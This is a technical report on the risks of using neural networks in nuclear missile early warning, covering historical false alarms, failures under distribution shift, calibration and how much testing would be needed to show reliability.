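Suppose P is the probability that an attack is real. Acting on the alarm has an average cost of (1 − P) × the cost of a false alarm. Ignoring it has an average cost of P × the cost of a miss. Acting is better when

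P > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss is 1,000 times worse than a false alarm, it makes sense to act once the probability of an attack reaches about 0.1 per cent. This reasoning applies to actions that do little harm if the alarm is false, such as calling a duty officer to the screen or, as happened in June 1980, sending bomber crews to their aircraft and starting the engines. Hart and Goldwater thought the 1980 decision prudent, because the bombers had only minutes to escape and the order did not commit them to an attack.

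Firing missiles is different because nobody can recall them. If launching by mistake were ten times worse than failing to launch under a real attack, the president would need to be more than 91 per cent sure that the attack was real. People disagree about that ratio, and it depends on what would survive an attack. Falcone and colleagues propose letting a president give a delayed launch order. Commanders could still carry it out if the president died, and the president could cancel it if the warning proved false. This would make waiting less dangerous, so the president would need to be surer before ordering an immediate launch.

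Each step in the warning process therefore needs its own threshold. A sensitive detector can be reasonable at the first step if its alarms lead only to another check. The same detector would be dangerous if its output directly triggered an action with serious consequences, or if officers later in the process took its alarm to mean that an attack was probable.

Too much scepticism is also dangerous. Nuño and Standley recall that American radar operators saw more than 50 aircraft approaching Pearl Harbor in 1941 and that headquarters told them the planes were friendly. They fear that operators who consider a surprise nuclear attack nearly impossible would explain away a real one in the same way. A low prior is justified over many peaceful days, but it makes a real attack harder to recognise.

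### What changes in a crisis

In a crisis, the probability of an attack goes up. If it rises from one in a million per day to one in 10,000, an alarm from the single illustrative detector becomes 91 per cent likely to be real instead of 9 per cent. The detector has not changed and is no less likely to raise a false alarm in a tense month than in a quiet one, but leaders have much better reason to believe a false alarm in the tense month.

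The 91 per cent figure is correct only if the new prior is correct, and in a crisis the prior is somebody's judgement of an enemy's intentions. If leaders think an attack is 100 times likelier than it really is, they will believe an alarm is 91 per cent likely to be real when the true figure is 9 per cent. They might also overlook changes in the false-alarm rate. In a crisis, forces move around more and opponents may jam sensors or feed them false data, all of which could cause more false alarms. If false alarms and attacks both became 100 times more common, an alarm would still be only about 9 per cent likely to be real.

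Leaders who expect to lose their missiles within minutes may also see waiting as more dangerous. If they already think war is coming, they may see less to lose by launching in error. Both pressures lower the confidence they require before launching, at the same time as the higher prior makes an alarm more believable. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, thinks officials might have launched bombers "or worse" if the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 had come during a time of serious tension or coincided with Soviet missile tests.

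### How many false alarms were there?

*Let's go No-LOW* cites a widely repeated figure of 20,784 "false indications of missile attacks" on the United States between 1977 and 1984, from the Center for Defense Information, a research group. The paper adds that more than 5 per cent of these needed a second look.

The number probably refers to something much more ordinary. The warning conferences had three levels: a missile display conference among duty officers, a threat assessment conference with more senior officers, and a missile attack conference with the president. Marsh reproduces NORAD's yearly counts, which add up as follows.

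| Type of conference, 1977–83 | Number |
|---|---|
| Routine missile display conferences | 17,796 |
| Missile display conferences on possible threats to North America | 999 |
| Threat assessment conferences | 6 |

Subtracting the routine total from 20,784 leaves 2,988 for 1984, which is close to the number of routine conferences in each of the few years before. Hart and Goldwater say that routine conferences dealt with events other than threatening or ambiguous launches, and that some followed changes to the sensors themselves. Most of the 20,784 were therefore probably not false warnings of attack. The 999 conferences on possible threats, about one every two and a half days, are a better measure of how often officers had to consider a possible attack.

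Even the number of conferences depends partly on procedure. It rose from 43 in 1977 to 255 in 1983, which Marsh attributes to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet tests and new criteria for calling a conference.

The six threat assessment conferences provide a rough check on the illustrative arithmetic. They averaged one false alarm every 426 days, more than 200 times the rate assumed for the imaginary detector. If the daily probability of an attack was one in a million, an alarm at that level would have had about a 0.04 per cent chance of being real. Officers who began by assuming that such an alarm was false therefore had good statistical reason to do so. Hart and Goldwater wrote in October 1980 that no missile attack conference had ever been held, so later checks had stopped every false alarm up to then.

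Four of the six conferences took place in 1979 and 1980, and Hart and Goldwater list their causes. Computer faults caused two, and the Soviet training launches caused one. The other began on 3 October 1979, when a radar in Oregon mistook a falling rocket body for a submarine-launched missile. Colonel William Odom, a White House military aide, took the call at four in the morning and later wrote that it made him wonder how to use "the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

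In *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), GAO, Congress's auditor, considered the computer faults preventable. It also warned that sensors could again mistakenly indicate a launch because "no system can be built to cover all exceptions". GAO's head, Bowsher, told Congress in 1985 that false events were still occurring.

### Thule, 1960

On 5 October 1960, the new warning radar at Thule in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and misidentified them as a possible missile threat. The site had reached its planned operational status five days earlier. Wright (2015) writes in *The Moon and Nuclear War* that NORAD received signals of a massive Soviet attack "with a certainty of 99.9 percent". *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, a history written for the Pentagon by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, gives a less alarming account. The system did not predict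 any impact points, and both NORAD and Strategic Air Command treated the alarm as false. Engineers later improved the gating, which filters out unwanted echoes.

Suppose the 99.9 per cent figure is accurate and meant that the radar would wrongly report an attack only once in 1,000 cases. If the chance of an attack before the warning was one in a million, the chance after it would have been only about 0.1 per cent, not 99.9 per cent. The radar had also been working for only five days, which gave officers more reason than usual to suspect a fault.

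### NORAD's computers, 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, screens at several American command posts showed a massive Soviet attack. At least ten fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without him aboard. Officers then checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles and cancelled the alert. Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* blames a training tape that someone had put into the live computer by mistake. The National Security Archive calls that a distortion. Software for simulating an attack was running as a test, and its output somehow moved into the regular warning display. NORAD's commander later said that engineers could not reproduce the exact failure.

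The alarm of 3 June 1980 came from a faulty chip that cost 46 cents. NORAD constantly sent test messages to other command posts in the same format as a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip randomly replaced some zeros with twos. Screens at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles and then 200, and crews started their engines. Hart and Goldwater give three reasons why officers soon concluded that the data were wrong: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different command posts had different numbers on their screens.

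*False Missile Alert* (1980), a U.S. Department of Defense memo from Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter, reports that NORAD then changed its software to catch a repeat, but the change did not immediately identify the fault when it returned on 6 June. Crews started their engines again. Brown was confident that people would catch such errors, but he worried that repeated false alarms could lead someone to ignore a real alarm.

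During one of these alarms, Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, received a 3 a.m. call reporting a huge attack. He was about a minute from telephoning Carter when he learned in another call that the report was false. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates this to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. The June date fits the time of the call better, because Hart and Goldwater put the start of the June alarm at 2:26 a.m. in Washington, while Forden puts the 1979 alarm shortly before 9 a.m.

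A false alarm from a neural network would probably be harder to recognise than the one in 1980. A network that classifies tracks raises an alarm when the data resemble the missiles in its training set, so its mistakes may look like a believable attack, as the simulation did in 1979. Every command post might also receive the same mistaken result. Officers would then depend on checking the sensors. That check worked in 1979 and 1980 because the faults were downstream of the sensors, but if a network had already filtered the sensor data, it might only show officers the same error. Falcone and colleagues imagine a warning operator who cannot access the raw data because of new machine-learning tools.

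### The Norwegian rocket, 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from an island off Norway to study the northern lights. Forden writes that to Russian radar technicians it looked like an American submarine missile of a type that might explode high in the atmosphere and blind Russia's radars before a larger attack. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had, for the first time, activated his "nuclear football", the device that connects him to his military advisers.

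Russia still had enough early-warning satellites to watch the American missile fields continuously, and Forden is fairly confident that they showed no attack coming from there, so Yeltsin had a reason to wait. This evidence suggests less danger than Forden's description of Russia as "poised, for a few moments at least", to launch a full nuclear attack.

The radar had correctly detected a rocket, and a second sensor watching the launch site would have confirmed the launch. The useful evidence was the absence of launches from the American missile fields. A detector trained to classify one track at a time would not use that evidence unless its designers gave it data beyond the individual track.

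## Why do neural networks fail on signals unlike their training data?

The calculations above treat a detector's false-alarm rate as fixed, but a neural network's measured rate holds only for data similar to those used to measure it. Training fits the network's weights to a set of examples and does not control what the network does with an input very different from all of them. A difference between the training data and the data the network receives in use, called a distribution shift, can change the rates of false positives and false negatives even when all the software works as designed.

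No public tests have examined this kind of failure on missile-warning data. The closest evidence comes from networks that recognise vehicles in radar images, find small targets in infrared images or classify satellite photographs. The mechanisms behind their failures should also apply to early warning because they follow from how training works, but the percentages from those tests are not estimates for a warning system.

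### New scenes and new angles

Synthetic aperture radar builds a picture of the ground from microwave echoes. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained a modern image network to tell apart 40 types of civilian vehicle in such pictures, using two simple settings, sandstone and bare soil. The network was right 96.8 per cent of the time on pictures from the same settings that were held back from training, but 22.8 per cent of the time on pictures from a factory, a city and a woodland, although it had trained on every vehicle type in them. Engineers usually test a network on held-back data, which here did not reveal this drop in accuracy.

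Shaya also measured how the radar's downward viewing angle affected accuracy. Each network trained on 230 pictures per vehicle type. Networks trained at a single angle scored 83 to 89 per cent at that angle. Average accuracy fell to 57 per cent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 per cent when it was 30 degrees away and 26 per cent when it was 45 degrees away. Spreading the same number of pictures over two or three angles did not help. Accuracy depended on having training data close to the test condition.

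Infrared early warning also involves finding a target of a few pixels against a cluttered background. Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) write in *Rethinking Generalizable Infrared Small Target Detection* that this task is highly sensitive to the type of sensor, the viewing conditions and the target itself. In *Rethinking Representations for Cross-Domain Infrared Small Target Detection*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on two public image collections at a time and tested them on a third. One recent design, MSHNet, found 95 per cent of the targets in one unfamiliar collection, with about 15 false-alarm pixels per million. In another, it found 87 per cent, with about 112 false-alarm pixels per million. The difference may be partly because the second collection is harder, but a designer who had seen only the first result would have expected about a seventh of the false-alarm pixels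 that MSHNet produced on the second.

Better design can reduce the problem. Fu and colleagues found that the collections differed mainly in phase, roughly the alignment of the light and dark waves that make up an image. They added components to MSHNet, including one that varies the phase during training. On the harder collection, false alarms fell from 112 to 42 pixels per million, and detection rose to 90 per cent.

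### Features that only accompany the right answer

Training strengthens any feature that helps to separate the examples, whether or not it belongs to the object. Shaya tested for this with MSTAR, a public American collection of radar pictures of ten military vehicles. His network identified 99.1 per cent of them correctly. He then hid the vehicles by blacking out the middle of every picture, in both training and testing, leaving only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. The network still identified the right vehicle 73.3 per cent of the time, against 10 per cent for guessing. Researchers have known about this weakness in MSTAR since 2004. The newer collection of 40 civilian types has the same weakness. With the vehicle hidden, accuracy was 63.3 per cent, against 2.5 per cent for guessing.

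The same shortcut did harm when the scene changed. These are the results for networks trained on sandstone and bare soil.

| What the network was given | Accuracy in familiar scenes | Accuracy in new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Vehicle and its immediate surroundings | 94.7% | 30.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |

Removing most of the background raised the network's accuracy in new scenes by eight points, so the background had caused some of its errors. But even then, accuracy fell from 94.7 to 30.8 per cent in new scenes, so most of the drop had other causes.

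Training on more radar data did not stop the network from relying on the background. Shaya repeated the tests with SARATR-X, a network first trained on about 180,000 radar images. In familiar conditions, its accuracy on whole pictures was about the same as that of the earlier networks, but with the vehicle hidden it scored four to six points higher, which means it had picked up more from the background.

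Something similar could happen in missile warning. Most recordings are of tests and regional launches, which tend to come from the same places. A network could learn to use the terrain or cloud around a test range as evidence of a missile. It might then raise a false alarm over glare near that range, or give a low score to a submarine-launched missile rising from empty sea. Nobody outside the programmes can tell whether this has happened, but engineers could easily check with Shaya's method, by removing the missile from recorded data and measuring how often a retrained network still gives the right answer.

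### High confidence on unfamiliar inputs

A network that chooses among several classes usually works out a raw score for each one and converts the scores into percentages with a formula called softmax:

confidence in class k = e^(score of k) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all classes

Suppose a network classifies objects as missile, jet or sunlight on cloud, and a meteor produces raw scores of 4, 1 and 0. Softmax turns these into about 94, 5 and 2 per cent. The meteor is none of the three, but the percentages must add up to 100, so the highest can never be below 33 per cent. Softmax also depends only on the differences between scores, so raw scores of −10, −13 and −14 would give the same 94 per cent for "missile", even if a score of −10 meant that the object looked very little like a missile.

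A network's confidence can even grow as an input becomes less like the training data. In the one-unit network described earlier, every measurement lay between 0 and 1. If a sensor fault gave a slow, low object (0.2 for both speed and altitude) a brightness of 3, its score would be 0.9999, compared with 0.89 for the ordinary missile.

In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that networks built from ReLUs, the most common kind of unit, become overconfident when an input moves far enough from the training data in almost any direction. A ReLU passes on a positive total and replaces a negative one with zero, so the network divides its possible inputs into regions and applies a linear formula in each. An input that moves far enough enters a region that goes on forever, where each class score changes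 at a constant rate. The gap between the highest score and the rest therefore keeps widening, and confidence approaches 100 per cent. The theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values have a maximum, or to other measurements that engineers have capped. Hein and colleagues also showed that a different type of network, built on distance from the training examples, becomes unsure far from them, so this overconfidence results from common designs rather than from learning in general.

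Recent networks for satellite images are overconfident under much milder shifts. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 image networks on satellite and aerial pictures, adding simulated cloud and other degradation in steps. It measured calibration as the average gap between a network's stated confidence and how often it was right. On two collections where every network received the same colour images, the gap was about 0.02 on clear pictures. At the third level of cloud, it was 0.25 for networks first trained on ordinary photographs and 0.44 for those first trained on satellite or aerial images. A gap of 0.44 could mean that a network reports 90 per cent confidence and is right 46 per cent of the time. Lehmann and colleagues also reviewed 152 papers presenting such satellite models, none of which reported a measure of calibration.

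Even a well-calibrated score becomes inaccurate if real events are rarer or more common than in training. Suppose half the tracks in a training set are missiles, and a network gives a new track a 99 per cent chance of being a missile. Among the Space Force's tracks, where real events are far rarer, the same evidence would imply only about an 8 per cent chance. Engineers can correct for this only if they know the true base rate.

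### Equally accurate networks that disagree

A network has so many weights that very different settings can fit the same examples about equally well. Training begins from random weights, which affect the setting it reaches, so networks trained on the same examples can agree on familiar data but disagree on unfamiliar data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*.

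US Navy and Air Force researchers trained 50 neural networks on simulated radar pictures of ten types of military vehicle, with heavy random noise added (Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues, 2025, *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*). The networks differed only in their random starting weights. The table gives the results for four of them, which the researchers chose to span the range of accuracy on real pictures.

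| Network | New simulated pictures | Real pictures, similar angle | Real pictures, steeper angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95.7% | 69.0% | 26.3% |
| B | 93.7% | 79.9% | 67.5% |
| C | 94.3% | 81.1% | 44.7% |
| D | 96.1% | 87.2% | 80.7% |

A and D are almost equally accurate on simulated data, but D is three times as accurate as A at the steeper angle. Across all 50 networks, accuracy ranged from 70 to 87 per cent on real pictures taken at a similar angle and from 11 to 96 per cent on those taken at the steeper one. The steep set had only 114 pictures of two vehicle types, which makes each figure imprecise, but sampling error could not produce a range that wide. A buyer with only simulated test data would have had no good reason to choose D over A.

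### How small a change can flip an output

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a network give the wrong answer. *ARMOR* (Wickramasinghe, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard method for radar pictures. The attacker calculates whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the network's error, changes all the pixels a little accordingly, trims any change that exceeds a set limit, then repeats the process. The usual limit for each pixel is 8/255 of the brightness range, or about 3 per cent, which people may not notice. According to *SRAW-Attack* (2026), the changes often have to be more visible in radar pictures than in photographs, because radar pictures contain less information to alter.

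Such small changes can work because they add up. Suppose a one-unit network takes in 10,000 pixels, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. Changing every pixel by 0.03 in whichever direction increases z raises z by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.03 = 3. That could take z from −1.5 to 1.5 and the score from 0.18 to 0.82, crossing any threshold between those scores. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move z by about 0.03.

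Adversarial examples show how a network can fail in the worst case, but they are little help in estimating how often ordinary noise will cause an error. An enemy could cause the worst case deliberately, but would need to know a good deal about the network and be able either to alter its input data or to control fairly precisely what a satellite or radar detects. An enemy could also tamper with the training data, which is one of the risks of retraining.

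The main defence is adversarial training, in which engineers alter examples during training and teach the network to classify them correctly. Wickramasinghe and colleagues consider it effective but note that it often requires a larger network, which takes more computing power to run. It also prepares the network only for the kinds and sizes of change that engineers chose to include.

### Why nuclear warning is a hard case

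A network that detects rocket plumes can train on many real launches, but one meant to recognise a large nuclear attack would have to rely on simulations. An attack could also differ from the launches on record in many ways at once, with many missiles in flight, unusual launch points and jamming.

Simulation is useful where engineers understand the physics. For newer or less tested missiles, Hruby and Miller suggest adding simulated signatures, based on models of rocket combustion, to the real recordings. They expect failures of the warning system itself to be harder to simulate, because so few have occurred that a simulation could easily be incomplete.

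Radar research shows how networks trained on simulated data can fail on real data. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026) describes a trade-off between detailed simulators, which are too slow to cover the full variety of real conditions, and fast, simplified ones, which produce pictures that don't match real ones at all. In Rainey and colleagues' experiment, networks trained on clean simulated pictures identified only 11 to 26 per cent of real ones. Adding strong random noise to the training pictures raised this to between 73 and 92 per cent, but the researchers found the best amount of noise by testing on those same real pictures. Engineers building systems to detect nuclear attacks have no real examples to tune a simulation against.

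A partial solution is to combine simulators that make different simplifications. In *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data*, Camus, Houssay and colleagues (2025) trained a network on the output of two simulators and reached almost 88 per cent accuracy on the real MSTAR pictures. Networks trained on real MSTAR pictures reach about 99 per cent, partly because the training and test pictures share backgrounds. The simulation results are encouraging, but the researchers knew the shape of the vehicles they simulated, and engineers may not know the shape of a foreign missile.

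Secret and changing designs cause a further problem. Shaya trained a network on pictures of 40 vehicle types from one angle, and of 30 of those types from an angle 45 degrees steeper. At the steeper angle, it identified the ten missing types only 9 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent when it had seen no vehicles at all from that angle. It mislabelled almost 90 per cent of the pictures of the missing types as one of the other 30. Shaya thinks the network had learned to associate the steeper angle with those 30 types. He did not measure how confident it was in its labels.

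A missile library could have the same kind of gap. If a warning network has trained on views of an old missile from every satellite but views of a new missile from only one, it might mistake the new missile for the old one when a different satellite sees the launch. Adding the missing views of other missiles to the library could make that mistake more likely.

Sensors change too. Infrared detectors lose sensitivity and individual pixels fail, so an identical plume may look different after several years. Since detection depends heavily on the type of sensor, a network's error rates could drift as its sensor ages, but there are no public measurements of this for warning satellites. Monitoring in service might catch a slow drift, but a new satellite changes the data suddenly, and at first there are few recordings from it to train on.

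### Anomaly detection

An anomaly detector learns only from normal operation, so it seems to avoid the shortage of attack data, but it flags anything new. A new satellite, a software update, an exercise or an unusual research rocket would all differ from what it had learned. In 1979 such a detector could have flagged the simulated attack on NORAD's screens, but it would have flagged a real attack for the same reason. Officers would still have to find the cause of each alert themselves.

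Some anomaly detectors also fail to flag things that are obviously new. A common type, the autoencoder, compresses its input into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the original. Engineers train it on normal data and flag any input it rebuilds poorly. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, proved that the simplest autoencoders can perfectly rebuild data that lie arbitrarily far from the training data.

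For example, suppose two measurements of a computer network, message traffic and processor load, are always equal in normal operation and range from 0 to 1. An autoencoder can compress each pair into its average and rebuild the pair by writing the average twice. If it receives 0.5 and 0.7, it rebuilds 0.6 and 0.6, and the error reveals a small departure from normal. If it receives 100 and 100, it rebuilds them exactly and reports no anomaly, although both readings are 100 times the previous maximum. The autoencoder has learned how the measurements relate to each other but not how large they should be. Bouman and Heskes prove that linear autoencoders can miss anomalies in this way, give a simple non-linear case, and reproduce the failure in experiments with more complex networks. A simple upper limit on each measurement would catch the anomaly in this example.

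Another approach is to train a generative model, which estimates how likely an input would be if it came from the same source as the training data. Unlikely inputs should be anomalies. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained one on small photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested it on photographs of house numbers. They measured likelihood by the number of bits needed to encode each pixel value, where fewer bits mean higher likelihood. New photographs of animals and vehicles needed 3.46 bits on average and the house numbers needed 2.39, so the model assigned a higher likelihood to pictures unlike any in its training set.

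The researchers found the same effect with two other types of generative model. They traced it partly to differences in how much the pictures vary. Pictures of house numbers vary less, so they are easier to encode. In a warning system, data from a sensor stuck near one value would also vary little, so a detector of this type might rate them as very normal.

Kim (2026) reports in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* that flow-based models still often give unfamiliar inputs a high likelihood. Kim's remedy compares each input with stored familiar examples and distorts it more the less it resembles them, which lowers its likelihood. On standard image tests, this restored the expected result that familiar inputs receive higher likelihoods than unfamiliar ones. However, the method relies on a good measure of resemblance, which is much of what the detector was supposed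 to provide.

### Remedies and where they fail

Engineers can recalibrate a network without retraining it by using temperature scaling, which divides all the raw scores by the same number before applying softmax. Dividing the meteor's scores of 4, 1 and 0 by two lowers the confidence in "missile" from 94 to 74 per cent. Engineers choose the number that makes confidence match accuracy on a set of labelled examples, so the correction works only to the extent that later data resemble those examples. Lehmann and colleagues found that it could not offset the effects of cloud and other shifts. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that under severe shifts, such recalibration can leave confidence less accurate than no correction, although recent networks remain better calibrated than older ones.

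An ensemble combines several separately trained networks and uses their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. This might well have helped with Rainey and colleagues' 50 networks, since their accuracy at the steeper angle varied so much. But the networks in an ensemble can also agree on a wrong answer, particularly if they trained on the same simulations. In Lehmann and colleagues' tests, ensembles could not counteract the loss of calibration either. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that methods based on this kind of uncertainty can get worse with more training data. The added data narrows the range of plausible weights, so disagreement shrinks even on inputs that resemble none of the training examples.

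Out-of-distribution detectors are designed to recognise unfamiliar inputs. Many use the classifier's confidence, which is assumed to be low for such inputs. Li and colleagues tested this on 14 image networks, with the threshold set to accept 95 per cent of familiar pictures. On average, the detectors also accepted more than 60 per cent of the unfamiliar ones. This happens because a classifier does not need to learn what makes unfamiliar things different. A network trained to separate trucks from cars may confidently classify a dog as a truck if the dog shares the features that distinguish trucks from cars.

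Other detectors measure how far an input lies from the training examples in the values of the network's last hidden layer. Rainey and colleagues tried one on their radar pictures and found it a poor guide to errors. For the four networks in the table, it flagged between 48 and 92 per cent of clean simulated pictures as outliers, although the networks identified 91 to 99 per cent of those pictures correctly. It was more useful on real pictures at a similar angle. Network A was right on 52 per cent of the pictures the detector flagged and 76 per cent of those it did not flag. At the steeper angle, the detector flagged the most pictures for network D, which was the most accurate of the four.

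Training a network on examples of "anything else" helps only if the unfamiliar signals it later receives resemble those examples, and it has a drawback. When Li and colleagues trained a network to assign low confidence to a set of unrelated pictures, its accuracy on altered versions of familiar objects fell by more than 10 per cent. In early warning, such training could lower a network's confidence in detecting a real missile seen through unusual cloud.

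A network can be designed to abstain and pass a case to a person. If it abstains only when its confidence is low, it will still answer when it is confidently wrong. Under the heaviest simulated cloud, the networks in Lehmann and colleagues' study were right only 15 per cent of the time on average but gave confident answers to nearly every picture.

Shaya suggests using known facts about the recording to decide when the software should abstain. For each possible vehicle type, the software would find the nearest angle in its training library and refer the picture to an analyst if the gap between the two angles was too large. A warning system could do the same with the satellite, viewing angle, region and season. This check doesn't depend on the network's confidence, but it covers only the differences that engineers thought to record.

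In nuclear warning, even a network that works properly might abstain during a real attack, because an attack would be one of the least familiar events it ever processed. That is acceptable if officers can assess the raw data within the few minutes available. If they have come to depend on the network, abstention would leave them without help during an attack.

To use conformal prediction, engineers set aside labelled examples that played no part in training and record how poorly the network scored the right label for each. They then set a limit that 99 per cent of these scores fall within. In use, the software lists every label whose score is within the limit, so an uncertain case might produce "missile or sunlight on cloud". The list is mathematically guaranteed to include the right label at least 99 per cent of the time on average, provided the new data come from the same mix as the examples.

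The guarantee holds on average, but *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) cautions that it need not hold for any particular group of cases. Only about 0.08 per cent of the Space Force's tracks are real, so software could omit "missile" from the list for every real missile and still meet a 99 per cent guarantee. Engineers could calibrate the software separately for missiles, but they would need enough real examples of the missiles that matter.

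The guarantee also fails under distribution shift. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) found that it held on familiar medical images but failed when the images changed or some conditions became more common. A war would change both the sensor data and the mix of events. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) recovers some of the lost reliability by using the network's own guesses as temporary labels for new data. This method produces longer lists, and a list that nearly always includes both "missile" and "not a missile" would be reliable but no use to an officer. The method's mathematical guarantee also depends on a limit to how far the data have shifted.

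### Which errors does conventional software share?

Hand-written software can also fail on unfamiliar data, as it did when the Thule radar misread echoes from the moon. The table separates errors that both kinds of software make from those that mainly affect learned software.

| Source of error | Hand-written rules | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| A case nobody foresaw | Fails if no rule covers it | Fails if no training example is close enough |
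| An ageing or new sensor | Fixed limits stop fitting the data | Any of many learned features may stop fitting |
| Wrong intelligence about a missile | Engineers set the wrong limits | The simulated examples are wrong |
| An irrelevant feature | Possible, but visible in the rule | Training can adopt one without anyone noticing |
| Versions that pass the same tests but disagree | Engineers can trace the difference to the code | A random start is enough to cause it |
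| High confidence on an unfamiliar input | Many rules report no confidence | Common with softmax |
| Tiny changes across many pixels | Matter mainly near a known limit | Can flip an answer in ways that are hard to predict |

Hand-written detectors are not necessarily more accurate than neural networks on new data. Fu and colleagues tested several, including Tophat, an infrared detector that found 70 per cent of the targets in the harder collection, with 621 false-alarm pixels per million. The unmodified MSHNet found 87 per cent, with 112 false-alarm pixels per million, although it had never trained on that collection. Neither result would be good enough for missile warning, but the comparison counts against keeping old software merely because it does not depend on training data.

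With hand-written rules, engineers can often find the cause of an error and correct it without changing the other rules, as they did at Thule. A neural network has no rule for the moon that they could edit. They could add a hand-written filter for lunar echoes before the signals reach the network, or train the network on examples of those echoes, but training would also change weights that it uses to identify missiles.

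## How much testing would show that the error rate is low enough?

The errors that matter most in nuclear warning are so rare that engineers will usually have to judge software on a test in which none occurred. Such a test puts an upper limit on the error rate but doesn't prove that the rate is zero.

Suppose a network gets a fraction p of cases wrong. If the test cases are independent of one another and representative of those the network will process in service, the chance that it gets through n of them without an error is (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians look for the error rate at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

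(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p when p is small. The result is known as the rule of three. After 300 trials without an error, the 95 per cent upper bound on the error rate is 3/300, or 1 per cent. If the error rate were any higher, the chance of seeing no errors in 300 trials would be less than 5 per cent. For 99 per cent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. At 95 per cent confidence, a single error during the test raises the 3 to about 4.7.

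The rule holds only if both of its conditions are met. Networks often fail on data unlike their training data, and a test with no errors on familiar cases gives no upper bound on how often they will fail on unfamiliar ones.

### What the Space Force's zero misses prove

The Space Force's track filter discarded no real event in its proof-of-concept study, but Sodders doesn't say how many of the 100,000-odd tracks were real. The filter can miss only real events, so n is the number of real tracks, and the bound on the miss rate depends heavily on it.

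| Mix of tracks | Real events | Upper bound on the miss rate | Real events missed at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the operators' workload | About 83 | 3.6% | About two a year |
| Half real, half false | 50,000 | 0.006% | One in about 250 years |

The last column assumes about 65 real events a year, the rate implied by the Space Force's figures. At that rate, recording 50,000 real events would take about 770 years. An even split is therefore possible only if the study counted real events more broadly, used several tracks of the same missile or added simulated missiles. Several tracks of one missile are not independent trials, and simulated missiles may not be representative of real ones.

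The 83 might not be independent either. If they came from 20 salvos of similar missiles, they would provide little more evidence than 20 independent trials, and the bound would rise to about 15 per cent.

The rule of three still holds even if engineers guaranteed the zero misses by setting the threshold just below the lowest-scoring of the n missiles, because the chance that more than a fraction p of future missiles will score below that missile is again (1 − p)^n. The rule fails if they also trained the model on those missiles, because a model usually gives higher scores to missiles it was trained on than to new ones.

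The study's other result, the 80 per cent cut in false tracks, is much more certain because common errors are easy to measure. There were nearly 100,000 false tracks to count, so chance alone would shift that figure by only about a quarter of a percentage point.

### One false attack assessment a century

No public document appears to set a limit on how often American warning systems may wrongly report an attack. Suppose the target were fewer than one false attack assessment a century, for a system that examines 6,500 tracks a month. The system would examine 7.8 million tracks in a century, so its error rate would have to be below one in 7.8 million. To show this with 95% confidence, by the rule of three, engineers would need about 23 million trials without an error, as many tracks as the system would examine in 300 years.

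To show with 95 per cent confidence that something happens less than once in a given period, engineers have to watch for three such periods without seeing it. More satellites would not shorten this wait. If the number of tracks doubled, trials would accumulate twice as fast, but the system would also need half the error rate per track to meet the same target.

| Target for false attack assessments | Error-free tracks needed | Error-free operation needed |
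|---|---|---|
| Fewer than one a year | 234,000 | 3 years |
| Fewer than one a decade | 2.3 million | 30 years |
| Fewer than one a century | 23 million | 300 years |
| Fewer than one in 1,000 years | 234 million | 3,000 years |

A system that only just met the target would probably fail this test. If it averaged one false assessment a century, it would have a 5 per cent chance of getting through 300 years without one. To have a 90 per cent chance of passing, it would have to average about one false assessment every 2,850 years.

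If the system made no errors on 100,000 tracks, about 15 months' worth, the test would support an upper limit no lower than 2.3 false assessments a year. If it made no errors on a 20-year archive, the limit would fall to about one false assessment every seven years, provided the old recordings still resembled what today's sensors produce.

### The classic results on ultra-reliable software

Aviation engineers faced this problem long before anyone proposed neural networks for missile warning. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper, Butler and Finelli considered software allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such software would fail on average once every ten billion hours, so testers running one copy should expect to wait 1.14 million years for the first failure. If they ran 10,000 copies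 at once, they should still expect to wait 114 years.

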